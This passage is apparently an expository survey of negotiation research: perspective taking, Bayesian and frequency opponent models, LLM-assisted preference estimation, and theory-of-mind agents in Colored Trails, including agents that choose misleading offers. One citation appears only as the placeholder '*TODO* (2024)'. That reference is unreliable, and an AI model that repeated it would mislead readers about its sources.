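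Other research casts doubt on whether imagining another person's perspective helps people judge that person more accurately. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) tested this in 25 experiments in *Perspective mistaking* and concluded in the title that accuracy "requires getting perspective, not taking perspective". In *Be Mindwise*, Epley describes an experiment with 104 couples in which one partner predicted the other's answers to twenty questions about attitudes. Without special instructions, the predictions were off by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. People who first wrote about a typical day in their partner's life and then imagined their partner's perspective did slightly worse, at 1.7. Those who had discussed the questions with their partner beforehand cut the error nearly in half. All three groups were about equally confident.

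Perspective taking might still help a negotiator if it leads her to ask questions and listen. The petrol station buyer could not have imagined the sailing trip, but he could have asked why the owner was selling. This would explain why telling people to take another person's perspective improved deals in negotiations, even though it doesn't improve guesses in other settings. This is a conjecture, because the three studies did not report how many questions people asked. A counterpart, unlike a spouse filling in a questionnaire, also has reasons to give misleading answers.

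In *Perspective Taking as a Means to Overcome Motivational Barriers in Negotiations* (2011), Trötschel, Hüffmeier and colleagues did measure accuracy, in experiments with students of various subjects at the University of Kiel. In the first experiment, 80 pairs acted as divorcing spouses and divided nine possessions. In the second, 60 pairs represented rival seafaring nations and divided 16 islands. Pairs could leave items unassigned, but then neither side got points for them. Half the pairs could improve their chance of a small cash prize by maximizing their own result, and the other half by maximizing the joint result. Unlike Galinsky and colleagues, the experimenters gave both members of a pair the same instruction, either to consider the other party's intentions and interests or to avoid being distracted by them.

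Perspective taking helped only the selfish pairs. For the islands that allowed trades, selfish negotiators who focused on themselves averaged 77 points each, compared with 105 for selfish perspective takers. Pairs who cared about the joint result averaged 102 or 103 with either instruction. Perspective taking made no significant difference for the islands that both nations valued equally, where one could gain only at the other's expense, as one would expect if perspective taking works by revealing trades.

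The improvement came from reaching more agreements. When Trötschel and colleagues divided each person's points by the number of items that person had obtained, they found no effect of perspective taking in either experiment. In a third experiment, they dropped the explicit perspective-taking instruction in case it had hinted that there were trades to find. Between offers, some participants instead did a supposedly unrelated card-sorting task that required them to predict another person's moves. Selfish pairs in this group again avoided deadlocks, and the results indicated that they did so by trading across issues.

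In the second experiment, perspective takers judged their counterpart's priorities more accurately than people who focused on their own perspective, but only about as accurately as someone guessing at random. Participants ranked the four raw materials on the islands by how much they thought the counterpart wanted each. A perfect ranking scored 0, a completely reversed one scored −8, and a random one would score −5 on average. Perspective takers scored −4.3 in the pairs aiming for a joint result and −5.3 in the selfish pairs. People who focused on their own perspective scored about −6, probably because many assumed that the counterpart's priorities matched their own.

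Yet the selfish perspective takers, who did no better than random, got 105 points each out of a possible joint total of 228. Giving up a false assumption may have been enough to keep them talking until they found items to exchange. This fits the earlier point that a negotiator can create value with only a rough idea of the counterpart's priorities. A better deal therefore doesn't prove that a negotiator modelled the counterpart accurately.

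### When empathy works better

In *When to Use Your Head and When to Use Your Heart* (2013), Gilin, Maddux and colleagues, again including Galinsky, looked for tasks in which empathy would be more useful. In the first of their four studies, students played a war game over several rounds, choosing whether to disarm or attack. Those with a stronger tendency to take others' perspectives earned more and kept the peace more often, but empathy did not predict success. The Program on Negotiation's *Perspective Taking and Empathy in Business Negotiations* suggests that more empathetic players had trouble predicting their counterparts' strategic moves.

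In the next two studies, students met in groups of three and then privately chose one of the others as a partner. Only students whose choice was mutual could compete for a cash prize, so they had to judge who liked them. Here the empathetic students did better. According to Scientific American's *Empathy in Negotiations Can Both Help and Hinder*, an instruction to empathize doubled the chance of a match. The task is quite different from bargaining over a contract, but it resembles choosing a business partner or building a coalition. A negotiator in that position has to know whether the other person wants to work with her before she can use what she knows about their priorities on delivery and payment.

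In *Seeing Their Side Versus Feeling Their Pain*, Longmire and Harrison (2018) combined 304 samples to separate the effects of perspective taking from those of empathic concern. They studied working life in general, so most of the evidence that perspective taking improves deals still comes from a small number of negotiation experiments.

### When people consider others and take more

Considering the other side can also lead people to take more for themselves. Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006), in *When perspective taking increases taking*, found that people who thought about the other members of their group said a smaller share was fair for themselves but took a larger one. The Program on Negotiation's *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking* describes an experiment in which participants divided a limited supply of good chocolate chips for a baking contest. Those who first considered what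 would be fair for everyone else set themselves a lower fair share than those who considered only what would be fair for themselves, yet they took more chips.

Epley describes a similar result with higher stakes. Four people each represented a fishing group, and the groups shared a stock of cod that would collapse if together they caught too much. They discussed a fair solution for 25 minutes, then each reported how much their own group would catch. Some participants first considered what each of the others would think fair. These participants became more distrustful and took more, and their fish stocks collapsed fastest.

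Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups*, attribute this to cynical expectations. People who look at a competitive situation from the others' side expect selfish behaviour, so they take more to avoid losing out. An abstract reproduced by MindBlog (2013) reports experiments that extend the idea to cheating. Perspective taking led people in competitive settings to act unethically to protect themselves from exploitation, but it encouraged kinder impulses in cooperative settings.

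These results are compatible with those from the job negotiation because the tasks give people different ways to act on a low opinion of others. A fisherman who expects the rest to overfish can catch more himself without anyone's agreement. A recruiter who expects a greedy candidate still needs him to sign, and the job exercise included trades that would satisfy him and also earn her points.

The experiments also differed in when participants considered the other side's views. Galinsky's recruiters thought about the candidate before and during the negotiation, so they could learn from his answers if they had misjudged him. In the fishing experiment, participants imagined the others' views after the discussion had ended, when nobody could correct a mistaken suspicion. No experiment described here varied only the timing, so we can only guess how much it matters.

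Competition alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause the harm. On the islands that allowed no trades, Trötschel's perspective takers did not reach significantly more deadlocks than negotiators who thought only of themselves. They too needed the other side's agreement to get anything, whereas the people taking chocolate chips could help themselves.

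## How programs infer preferences from offers and messages

Most programs that estimate a counterpart's priorities assume that a party gives up first what it values least. Suppose the supplier offers an earlier delivery date in his second offer and an even earlier one in his third, but insists on payment within 30 days each time. Payment probably matters more to him than delivery, and the buyer's program can work this out without asking him.

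Programs also get more evidence than people do. Two people may exchange only ten offers, while two programs can exchange thousands in less than a minute, according to *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015), a survey of nearly two decades of work.

Niemann and Lang, whose method the survey describes, turn the assumption into a formula. They estimate an issue's weight as 1 − c, where c is the share of the issue's range that the counterpart has conceded between two offers. A supplier who has moved 40 per cent of the way on delivery and 10 per cent on payment gets raw weights of 0.6 and 0.9, or 0.4 and 0.6 after scaling them to sum to 1. A similar rule works for bundles of objects. A counterpart who first asks for X and Y, and later for X and Z, probably values Y more than Z.

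Two offers are weak evidence of the supplier's preferences. The supplier may have moved the delivery date just because a lorry was free that week. A program therefore needs to combine many weak clues, and the most popular method is Bayesian inference.

### Bayesian inference

A Bayesian program keeps a list of hypotheses about the counterpart and gives each a probability. After every offer, it multiplies each probability by the offer's *likelihood*, which is the probability of that offer if the hypothesis were true. It then rescales the results to sum to 1.

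Suppose the buyer's program considers only two hypotheses, that payment matters most to the supplier or that delivery does, and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. The supplier's next offer holds firm on payment. The program assumes that he would make such an offer with probability 0.8 if payment mattered most to him and 0.3 if delivery did. The probability that payment matters most is now

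(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

A second offer of the same kind raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.88. If the counterpart then gives way on payment, which has a likelihood of 0.2 under the first hypothesis and 0.7 under the second, that probability falls to 0.67.

The hard part is finding the likelihoods, which were assumed in the example. Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, derived them from an assumption about how negotiators concede.

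Each of their hypotheses has two parts. The first ranks the issues by importance. With n issues, the one with rank r, where 1 is the least important, gets the weight 2r/(n(n + 1)). Two issues therefore get weights of 2/3 and 1/3, whatever the counterpart's true weights are. These weights are crude, but a ranking is usually enough to propose a trade across issues. The second part is a guess at how the counterpart scores the possible results on each issue. The score may rise steadily across the range, fall steadily, or peak somewhere inside it.

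Hindriks and Tykhonov then assume that the counterpart opens with the best possible deal for itself and gives up 0.05 of its utility in every round. In round t, its offer should be worth

u′(t) = 1 − 0.05t

to the counterpart. For each hypothesis, the program calculates what the offer would actually be worth to the counterpart if that hypothesis were true. The closer this value, u, is to the predicted one, the higher the likelihood, which follows a bell curve with spread σ:

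likelihood ∝ exp(−(u − u′)² / 2σ²)

In round 4, for example, the supplier's offer should be worth 0.80 to him. He asks for his favourite payment terms, which score 1, and a delivery date that scores 0.4. If payment matters most to him, the offer is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.80, as predicted. If delivery matters most, it is worth only 0.60. With a spread of 0.1, this one offer raises the probability that payment matters most from 0.5 to 0.88, but with a spread of 0.2 it raises it only to 0.62. A smaller spread makes the program learn faster, but mistakes also do more harm if the counterpart doesn't concede as predicted.

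A party that opens with its ideal deal asks for its favourite result on every issue, whichever issue matters most to it. A program can therefore learn those favourite results from the opening offer, but not how much weight the party gives each issue.

Hindriks and Tykhonov tested their method in an agent that looks for deals equally good for itself and proposes the one with the highest expected value to the counterpart. It lowers its own target only when it can no longer improve the offer in this way. In one test, the agent played the dealer in a negotiation over a service, with four issues and 810,000 possible deals. The buyer always used the same strategy. The dealer got a utility of 0.83 and the buyer 0.76. When the dealer instead conceded by looking only at its own utility, it got 0.64 and the buyer 0.56. A third dealer, which made offers similar to the buyer's last one but assumed that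 all issues mattered equally, got 0.78, and the buyer got 0.77. Compared with that dealer, the one that inferred the buyer's preferences got 0.05 more, and its buyer got 0.01 less.

The method needs much more computation as issues are added. With m possible score patterns for each of n issues, the program has to track n! × mⁿ hypotheses, which is 240,000 for four issues with ten patterns each and more than 10¹⁶ for ten issues. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore designed a scalable version that estimates each weight and each score pattern separately, treating its current estimates of all the others as correct. They tried it on a scenario with ten issues and about seven million possible deals. The scalable version reached a better final deal than the other strategies, but without advance knowledge of the domain it sometimes made offers that were worse for both sides than its earlier ones.

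### When the counterpart does not concede as assumed

The steady concession of 0.05 per round is a guess about an unfamiliar counterpart. Suppose payment matters most to the supplier, and he makes the offer described above in round 4 and then repeats it. The program starts round 4 with a probability of 0.5 for each hypothesis and uses a spread of 0.1.

| Round | Predicted value of his offer to him | Probability that payment matters most |
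|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Although the supplier has changed nothing, by round 9 the program assigns a probability close to 1 to the opposite of his true preferences. It predicts that his offer by then will be worth 0.55 to him. His actual offer would be worth 0.60 to him under the false hypothesis and 0.80 under the true one, so the false hypothesis fits the prediction better.

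Hindriks and Tykhonov suggest a safeguard for erratic counterparts. If the probabilities stay roughly equal after many offers, the program isn't learning anything and can hold out for an acceptable offer. This would not help here, because the probabilities are far from equal. A wider spread would slow the error down. A program could also consider several concession patterns at once, which their framework allows.

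The assumption that the order of concessions reveals priorities fails with other counterparts. If the supplier concedes by the same proportion on every issue, the order doesn't show which issues matter most to him. He may also change his strategy in response to the buyer's offers, so that a pattern from the first ten rounds no longer holds in the next ten. And if he knows that a program is analysing his offers, he can deliberately concede in a misleading order.

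### Frequency models

A frequency model estimates preferences by counting, so it needs no concession schedule. If an issue's value stays the same from one of the counterpart's offers to the next, the model raises that issue's weight. It also counts how often each value appears in those offers to estimate which values the counterpart prefers.

A simple version might start with weights of 0.5 for payment and 0.5 for delivery. After each offer, it adds 0.1 to the weight of any issue that has not changed, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If the supplier keeps changing the delivery date but never the payment terms, payment's weight rises to 0.55 after one such offer and 0.81 after ten. If he repeats the same offer, both issues gain equally and the weights stay the same, so the repetition doesn't distort the estimate.

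Counting also takes little computation. It grows roughly in proportion to the number of issues, so ten issues take about two and a half times as much as four.

The model can give too much weight to an issue that stays the same across offers for reasons other than importance. If both sides want the frames in a single shipment, for example, neither proposes anything else, and the model gives the number of shipments a large weight even if the supplier hardly cares about it. Frequency models also assume that a counterpart offers its preferred results more often, but its offers depend on its bidding strategy as well as its preferences. And they need many offers, which people, unlike programs, usually don't make.

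### How much the models add

Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues compared the two kinds in *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*. They took models from agents in an annual competition for negotiating programs and put them all into the same agents. They had good reason to doubt that the models helped, since agents without any model had won the competition.

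Their agents used the model only to pick the deal that seemed best for the counterpart from those about equally good for themselves. They played eight counterparts in seven scenarios, which had between 27 and 188,160 possible deals. One set of matches had a three-minute limit, so a slow model left time for fewer offers. In the other set, the clock stopped while an agent was computing. The 17,920 matches would take a single computer nearly two months. The table shows the agents' own average scores, from 0 to 1, for some of the models.

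| Counterpart model | Three-minute limit | No time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0.7285 | 0.7235 |
| HardHeaded (frequency) | 0.7260 | 0.7196 |
| IAMhaggler (Bayesian) | 0.7178 | 0.7111 |
| Smith (frequency) | 0.7156 | 0.7199 |
| None | 0.7125 | 0.7050 |
| Scalable Bayesian | 0.7077 | 0.7124 |

Under the time limit, frequency models did best and the scalable Bayesian model did worse than no model, partly because it was slow. Matches with it averaged about 4,800 rounds, compared with 7,400 without a model. When thinking time did not count against the limit, the scalable Bayesian model helped, but it still did worse than the frequency models. Baarslag and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to the stronger assumptions that Bayesian models make about the counterpart's strategy.

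Perfect knowledge of the opponent's preferences raised an agent's result by only 0.016 on average, or about 2 per cent, and the best frequency model captured more than four fifths of that gain. The gain varied widely between scenarios. It was 0.041 in the largest scenario but not significant in three small ones, probably because two programs can try every possible deal there many times over in three minutes. The gain was also larger where the typical deal was further from the Pareto frontier, with a correlation of 0.78 for the four best models. In those scenarios, agents had more to gain by finding a good trade and were less likely to find one by chance.

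The gain depended just as much on the counterpart. Perfect knowledge added 0.068 against a tough agent named Gahboninho, but only 0.0015 against HardHeaded, a competition agent that already used a good counterpart model. If one party already proposes efficient trades, the other has few left to find.

The tests also confirmed that Bayesian models do worse when the counterpart doesn't follow the expected pattern. Against a counterpart that worked through every possible deal from its best to its worst, an agent did 0.054 worse with the scalable Bayesian model than with no model. Against one that made offers at random, an agent did 0.039 better with the best frequency model than with no model, and slightly worse with either Bayesian model. The random counterpart had no concession pattern to find, but a frequency model treats all of a counterpart's offers as about equally attractive to that counterpart,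 which was correct in this case.

In these figures, a better result means more for the agent itself. The study does not report the counterpart's result separately, but agreements moved closer to two standard benchmarks of a fair deal, partly because the agents used their models only to find offers that were better for the counterpart and no worse for themselves.

The tournament also did not measure how accurate each model's estimates were. Baarslag and colleagues recommend in their survey that researchers measure both accuracy and results, since a good result may come from the rest of a program's strategy rather than its model. An experiment from 2026 shows how far accuracy and results can diverge.

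### Combining language models with explicit estimators

Programs that only analyse offers ignore remarks such as "we have to be paid by the end of the month". A language model can interpret such a remark, and a formula can then combine that interpretation with the counterpart's other messages and offers.

*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* extends Hindriks and Tykhonov's method to use messages as well as offers. A language model first converts each message into a target, such as an issue or a comparison between two options, and a stance towards it, such as "prefer" or "oppose". The program then calculates how likely that statement would be under each hypothesis. It sets the probability that a party expresses a preference for an issue equal to that issue's share of the total weight. If payment has a weight of 0.8 under one hypothesis and 0.2 under the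 other, one remark that payment matters raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.8. The program multiplies the likelihood of the message by the likelihood of the accompanying offer.

Multiplying the two treats words and offers as independent evidence, so when the supplier says payment matters and also holds firm on it, the program may count the same clue twice. The method also assumes people broadly tell the truth, so a false remark shifts the estimate as much as a true one.

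The test scenario was a six-party dispute over a sports facility, with five issues to settle. Only 21 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to at least five parties, including the two with a veto, and only 3 were acceptable to all six. Each method ran 500 times with the language model GPT-4.1. The table shows how often all six parties agreed when every party used the method. It also shows the mean squared error of the leading party's estimates of the others' scores, where lower is better.

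| Method | Agreement of all six | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Words and offers, Bayesian | 62 per cent | 159 |
| Offers only, Bayesian | 56 per cent | 189 |
| Language model guesses the scores directly | 32 per cent | 163 |
| No explicit estimate | 37 per cent | – |

Average accuracy doesn't explain the results. The direct guesses were almost as accurate as the best method's estimates, yet they led to about half as many full agreements and did no better than making no explicit estimate. The offers-only method had the largest error and still came second. The study suggests that the combined method did well because its errors were spread more evenly across the parties. That may be part of the explanation, but its errors ranged from 99 to 217, which is not much narrower than the direct guesses' range of 96 to 238. Another possibility is that Bayesian estimates change gradually from round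 to round, while a language model that guesses afresh may contradict its earlier guesses and so make inconsistent proposals.

The evidence for adding words to an explicit estimator is much weaker than the evidence for using an estimator at all. With 500 runs per method, a difference of 6 percentage points is about two standard errors, which is only borderline evidence of a real effect. When only the leading party estimated preferences, the two methods were nearly equal, at 46 and 45 per cent. The offers-only method was slightly more likely to produce a deal that at least five parties could accept, at 92 per cent compared with 89.

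*GENEGO*, a negotiating agent presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, estimates only the order of the counterpart's priorities. It breaks the conversation down into comparisons between two items at a time and combines them with a *Bradley–Terry model*, which statisticians have used since 1952 to rank competitors from the results of their matches. Each item gets a positive strength, s. As *TODO* (2024), a paper on training language models from human preferences, sets out the formula, the probability that item i ranks above item j is

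P(i above j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Suppose payment beats delivery in three comparisons out of four, and delivery beats the warranty just as often. Strengths of 9 for payment, 3 for delivery and 1 for the warranty fit these results exactly. They imply that payment would beat the warranty nine times out of ten, even if the supplier has never compared the two.

Comparisons from real conversations will sometimes contradict each other, and no set of strengths will fit them all. A program then looks for the strengths that make the observed comparisons most probable. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks data-analysis agents this way, also applies a small penalty to extreme values, because an item that won all its comparisons would otherwise get an infinite strength. The model is useful to a negotiator mainly because one misread sentence doesn't decide the whole ranking.

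*GENEGO* identified the exact order of priorities on 82 per cent of turns and the top priority on 97 per cent. The first figure is more impressive the more items there are, since a random guess at the order would be right one time in six with three items but one time in 120 with five.

The agent also estimates how reliable its ranking is using a *bootstrap*, which repeats a calculation on random resamples of the data to see how much the answer varies. The ranking was correct 94 per cent of the time when confidence was high and 14 per cent when it was low. An agent can use this confidence estimate to decide whether to propose a trade or ask another question.

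In negotiations over several issues, *GENEGO* averaged 22.0 points, about 15 per cent more than the 19.1 averaged by a strong agent that relied on a prompt alone. Besides the ranking model, *GENEGO* keeps a record of every offer it has made or agreed to, and follows a tit-for-tat rule that stops it from going below its own walk-away point. These two additions may account for much of the gain, because prompt-only agents tend to forget their earlier offers and to concede just to keep the conversation going. The score also counts only the agent's own points, so a higher score can come from better trades or from conceding less.

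### Why limits are harder to infer than priorities

All these methods estimate what the counterpart wants, but none estimates its reservation value, the worst deal it would accept. A program can start inferring priorities from the second offer, because every concession is evidence of how much the issues matter relative to each other. Offers reveal much less about when the counterpart would prefer no deal. When the supplier offers to sell a frame for 405 euros, he shows that his limit is no higher than 405 but not how far below it lies, and the talks usually end before he reaches it.

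The existing methods assume that a negotiator stops conceding near their limit as the deadline approaches. If a supplier asks for 440 euros, then 420, 410 and 405, the shrinking steps suggest a limit of about 400. But a supplier who would accept 360 could make the same offers to appear close to his limit, or while waiting for the buyer to move. To tell these cases apart, a program has to know something about the supplier's strategy or deadline.

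Baarslag and colleagues found that every method for estimating reservation values in their survey dealt with a single issue, such as price, and made strong assumptions. The oldest and most popular method, by Zeng and Sycara, starts with a list of possible reservation values and takes their initial probabilities from earlier negotiations. Others assume that the counterpart concedes according to a particular formula in which the reservation value and the deadline determine each other. Estimating reservation values across several issues, against a counterpart with an unknown strategy, was still an open problem.

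Programs can also learn from records of past negotiations. Oshrat and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, used a database of negotiations with people whose preferences they knew. They assumed that anyone who proposed a deal would also have accepted it, and from this they estimated how likely a new counterpart was to accept any given offer. This requires records of many negotiations with similar people, which a large company that buys from hundreds of suppliers can collect but a supplier who negotiates with it once a year cannot.

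## Reasoning about what the other side believes

The programs described so far interpret a counterpart's offers but do not account for the possibility that the counterpart may be interpreting theirs. A negotiator who does account for this is using second-order theory of mind, and can choose offers partly for what they reveal. In *Negotiating with other minds*, de Weerd and colleagues tested whether the extra reasoning helps. They built software agents that used different orders of theory of mind and had them bargain with one another, and then with people.

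### A game with hidden goals

The agents play Colored Trails, a board game that researchers use to study how people and programs make decisions together. The board is a five-by-five square of tiles, each randomly given one of five colours. Two players start on the central tile, each with four chips drawn at random from the same five colours. A player moves to a neighbouring tile by handing in a chip of that tile's colour. Each player's goal is one of the twelve tiles at least three steps from the centre, and neither player knows the other's goal.

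A player gets 100 points for every step towards the goal, 500 for reaching it, and 50 for every unused chip. In the paper's main example, an agent's goal is three steps away, but its chips only take it two steps. It has two grey chips left over, so its score without a deal is 200 + 100 = 300, which is its reservation value. It needs one white chip to reach the goal, and its counterpart has three. If it trades both grey chips for one white chip, it reaches the goal with no chips left and scores 800.

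Each colour is like an issue in a contract, and the hidden goal determines how much each colour matters. The earlier additive formula can't represent these preferences, because the value of a chip depends on the player's other chips. The white chip is worth 600 points to a player who needs it for the last step and 50 to one who doesn't.

The players take turns proposing a new division of the eight chips. The player who receives an offer can accept it, make a counteroffer, or withdraw, in which case both keep their original chips. There is no deadline, but each player loses one point every round. Every game uses a new board, new chips and new goals, so the agents almost never see the same situation twice.

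### Zero order: learning which offers succeed

The zero-order agent doesn't represent the counterpart's goal at all. It only estimates b(O), the probability that the counterpart will accept offer O, and calculates what making the offer is worth:

EV(O) = b(O) × π(O) + (1 − b(O)) × π(D₀)

Here π(O) is the agent's own score if the counterpart accepts, and π(D₀) is its score with the original chips. The agent makes the offer with the highest expected value if that value is higher than what it would get by accepting the counterpart's last offer or by withdrawing. Otherwise it accepts or withdraws, whichever gives it the higher score.

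The agent learns b(O) from earlier games by counting chips and ignoring their colours. If the counterpart has accepted 220 of 250 offers of two chips for one, the agent starts the next game by giving every such offer a 0.88 probability of being accepted. In the example, offering two grey chips for one white would then have an expected score of 0.88 × 800 + 0.12 × 300 = 740. The agent could also ask for two white chips in exchange for one grey, which would give it 900 points if the counterpart accepted. That offer is better only if the counterpart would accept it more than 73 per cent of the time.

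During a game, the agent revises these probabilities after every offer. Suppose the counterpart offers a grey chip for a black one and so keeps its three white chips. The zero-order agent then thinks the counterpart is less likely to part with a white chip, although the counterpart may have no use for them. How much the agent revises depends on its *learning speed*, a number from 0 to 1. At 0 it revises nothing and repeats the same offer until it gets a proposal it likes. At 1 it assumes that the counterpart will accept hardly anything except what the counterpart itself has proposed.

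### First order: working out the counterpart's goal

A first-order agent considers what it would do in the counterpart's position. For each of the twelve possible goals, it calculates how the offer of grey for black would change the counterpart's score. It rules out every goal for which the score would not rise, since nobody would propose a deal worse for them than walking away.

The agent then compares the remaining goals. A counterpart with a goal in the bottom left corner would gain 50 points from the trade, but could have gained 150 by offering a white chip instead of the grey one, so the agent considers that corner unlikely. A counterpart with a goal in the bottom right corner would gain 600 points, so the agent considers that corner much more likely than before. Hindriks and Tykhonov's program had to assume how fast a counterpart concedes, while this agent assumes that the counterpart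 chooses offers the way the agent would.

The agent also uses the counterpart's point of view to choose its offers. In the example, it can reach its goal by giving two grey chips for one white, or by giving two grey chips and a black one for two whites. Either trade leaves the agent with 800 points. But for a counterpart heading for the bottom left corner, the first offer is worth 50 points and the second 200. The second offer is better for almost any goal the counterpart might have, so the agent proposes it.

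For each possible goal, the agent predicts one of three responses to an offer:

- If the counterpart would accept, the offer is worth the score it gives the agent.
- If the counterpart would withdraw, the offer is worth the agent's original score.
- If the counterpart would make a counteroffer, the offer is worth the agent's score from that counteroffer or its original score, whichever is higher.

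The agent weights the results by how likely each goal is. It may make an offer that it expects the counterpart to refuse, to get a useful counteroffer. It also tracks how well its predictions match the counterpart's behaviour, and relies more on its zero-order estimates when the match is poor.

### Second order: choosing offers for what they reveal

A second-order agent considers that the counterpart may be ruling out the agent's possible goals in the same way. In another of the paper's examples, the agent compares two offers by what a first-order counterpart would conclude from them. The first offer would make no sense for five of the agent's twelve possible goals, so the counterpart could narrow them to seven. The second would leave ten.

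To reveal its needs to the counterpart, the agent makes the more informative offer, even if it expects a refusal. The counterpart can then propose a trade that suits both. The owner of the bicycle shop does something similar if she opens by offering a higher price for delivery in April. The supplier may refuse that price, but he learns that the date matters to her.

The agent can use the same calculation to find an offer that would mislead the counterpart. It can exaggerate the value of the chips it has and play down the value of those it wants, so that the counterpart asks for less in exchange. Similarly, the shop owner could open by insisting on a long warranty that she doesn't need, and later demand something in return for giving it up. The agent chooses the offer it expects to score higher, whether or not that offer is honest.

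If an agent makes a misleading offer that it would still gain from, the offer can make other goals look more likely, but the counterpart can't rule out the agent's true goal. To make the counterpart rule it out, the agent would have to propose a deal that would leave it worse off, and risk the counterpart accepting it.

### Who gained in the simulations

De Weerd and colleagues had each pair of agents play 200 practice games and then 1,000 that counted, and repeated this ten times. They left out games in which a player could reach the goal without trading, and they varied both agents' learning speeds. They expected agents with higher-order theory of mind to score more than lower-order ones, and the joint score to rise when either agent used a higher order.

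| Orders of the two agents | Own scores | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero and zero | The slower learner usually gains, but both lose if neither learns | Over 400 points at best, when both have a learning speed of about 0.2 |
| First and zero | The zero-order agent gets more, and does best if it never learns | No higher than for two zero-order agents |
| First and first | The slower learner generally gets more | Highest when both learn fast |
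| Second and zero | As for first and zero | As for first and zero |
| Second and first | The second-order agent typically gets more, whatever the learning speeds | Depends mostly on the first-order agent's learning speed |
| Second and second | Nearly equal | Highest when both learn slowly, but below the best for two zero-order agents |

The expectation about own scores was partly right. Second-order agents scored higher than first-order agents, but first-order agents scored lower than the zero-order agents they played against. The expectation about joint scores was wrong, since two agents with no theory of mind could reach the highest joint score.

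Agents are unlikely to keep learning fast, however. A zero-order agent usually gains by learning more slowly than its counterpart, because the counterpart then does most of the conceding. If the more successful agents spread through a population, as de Weerd and colleagues suppose, learning speeds fall until nobody concedes or makes a deal. When both agents are first-order, learning speeds stop falling at about 0.2, because the agents do badly below that. They continue to negotiate, but their joint score is lower than it could be if both learned fast.

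First-order reasoning helped so little because its benefits went mostly to the other side. When a stubborn zero-order agent repeats the offer it likes best, the first-order agent works out what that agent wants and finds a deal that satisfies it. The first-order agent does better than it would with no deal, but the stubborn agent gets the larger share. In a purely competitive game, predicting the other player could only help the one who predicts, but here it also helped the agent that didn't try to understand its counterpart.

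The first-order agent also often misjudged its counterpart, because it assumed that both learned at the same speed. A fast learner therefore expected the counterpart to give up quickly, and made generous offers to keep it from leaving. A slow learner expected the counterpart never to give way. When a first-order agent with a learning speed of 0.4 or less had to open against a zero-order agent, it withdrew without making an offer. The paper's claim that first-order reasoning prevents a breakdown holds only for agents that learn fast enough. Two zero-order agents failed completely only if neither learned at all.

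A second-order agent has an advantage because it can use its own offer to change what the counterpart believes, which leads the counterpart to propose something the agent wants. This works only if the counterpart draws conclusions from offers, so second-order reasoning added nothing against zero-order agents. The advantage also didn't depend on an accurate model of the counterpart. First-order agents scored well against zero-order agents when both learned at the same speed, which made the first-order agents' model correct, but second-order agents did no better with a correct model than with a wrong one.

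When two second-order agents met, the learning speed that gave each the best score also gave the best joint score. Neither could gain by becoming more stubborn, and they divided the points almost equally. De Weerd and colleagues stress that the agents acted purely out of self-interest, since they place no value on fairness or on the other's score. Their joint score was still below the zero-order maximum, partly because they spent rounds on offers meant to be refused.

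Second-order agents may have done well partly because they planned further ahead. A zero-order agent considers only whether the counterpart will accept, a first-order agent also predicts the counteroffer, and each further order extends the prediction by another step. The simulations did not include an agent that plans equally far without attributing beliefs, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage came from reasoning about beliefs.

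### People against the agents

People rarely seem to reason this way in one-shot laboratory games. De Weerd and colleagues cite an estimate that people use about 1.5 steps of reasoning about others on average, and in later work they add a second estimate of about half a step.

Twenty-seven students at the University of Groningen each played 24 games, eight each against zero-order, first-order and second-order agents. The students knew they were playing a computer, which the experimenters presented as a series of different clients, but they did not know that its depth of reasoning would change. They had 60 seconds for each decision, and a game ended after six offers. The three students with the highest scores won €15, €10 and €5. The agents kept no information from one game to the next, so every student faced the same agents.

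To estimate how the students reasoned, the researchers used a third-order agent to compare the students' offers with those that zero-order, first-order and second-order agents would have made. The offers resembled those of first-order and second-order agents more than those of zero-order agents. Resemblance to second-order offers rose when the student was playing a second-order agent (p < 0.001), while resemblance to the other two kinds didn't change significantly. People usually need many rounds to adjust to a counterpart that reasons about them, according to the first report of the experiment, *Savvy software agents can encourage the use of second-order theory of mind* (de Weerd, Broers and Verbrugge, 2015), but these students adjusted within a few games.

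This is good evidence that the students changed their offers, but weaker evidence that they thought about nested beliefs. A second-order agent opens with offers that signal its interests. A student who simply responded with an offer that also showed their interests could look like a second-order reasoner to the observing agent. The researchers had also picked games in which the three orders would lead to different results, so the difference may be smaller in ordinary negotiations.

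The scores show who gained from each pairing:

| Agent's order | Student's score compared with the agent's | Distance from the Pareto frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 60 points higher | In between |
| First | 50 points lower | Furthest |
| Second | No significant difference | Closest |

The two reports give scoring scales that differ by a factor of ten, so the direction of these differences is more informative than their size. First-order agents, which had lost out to stubborn programs in the simulations, got more than the students did, but their deals were the least efficient. A company that wanted its negotiating agent to beat its human counterpart would choose the first-order agent, while one that wanted efficient deals would choose the second-order agent.

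None of the pairs reached the frontier. De Weerd and colleagues suspect that the time limit led students to settle for worse offers than they could have found, although time ran out only four times. Both sides usually did better, by about 15 points, when the agent made the first offer, but students facing second-order agents did better when they opened themselves. Zero-order and first-order agents open with a typically generous offer that they expect the counterpart to accept, whereas second-order agents open with a signal. Partly because of these results, De Weerd and colleagues suggest using second-order agents to train negotiators.

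### Unpredictable negotiations

First-order agents did better in a later study, *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022). Two bidders each make a single offer to a responder at the same time, and she accepts the one that is worth more to her, or neither. All three players can see the board, the chips and everyone's goal, so a bidder has no preferences to infer but doesn't know what the rival will offer.

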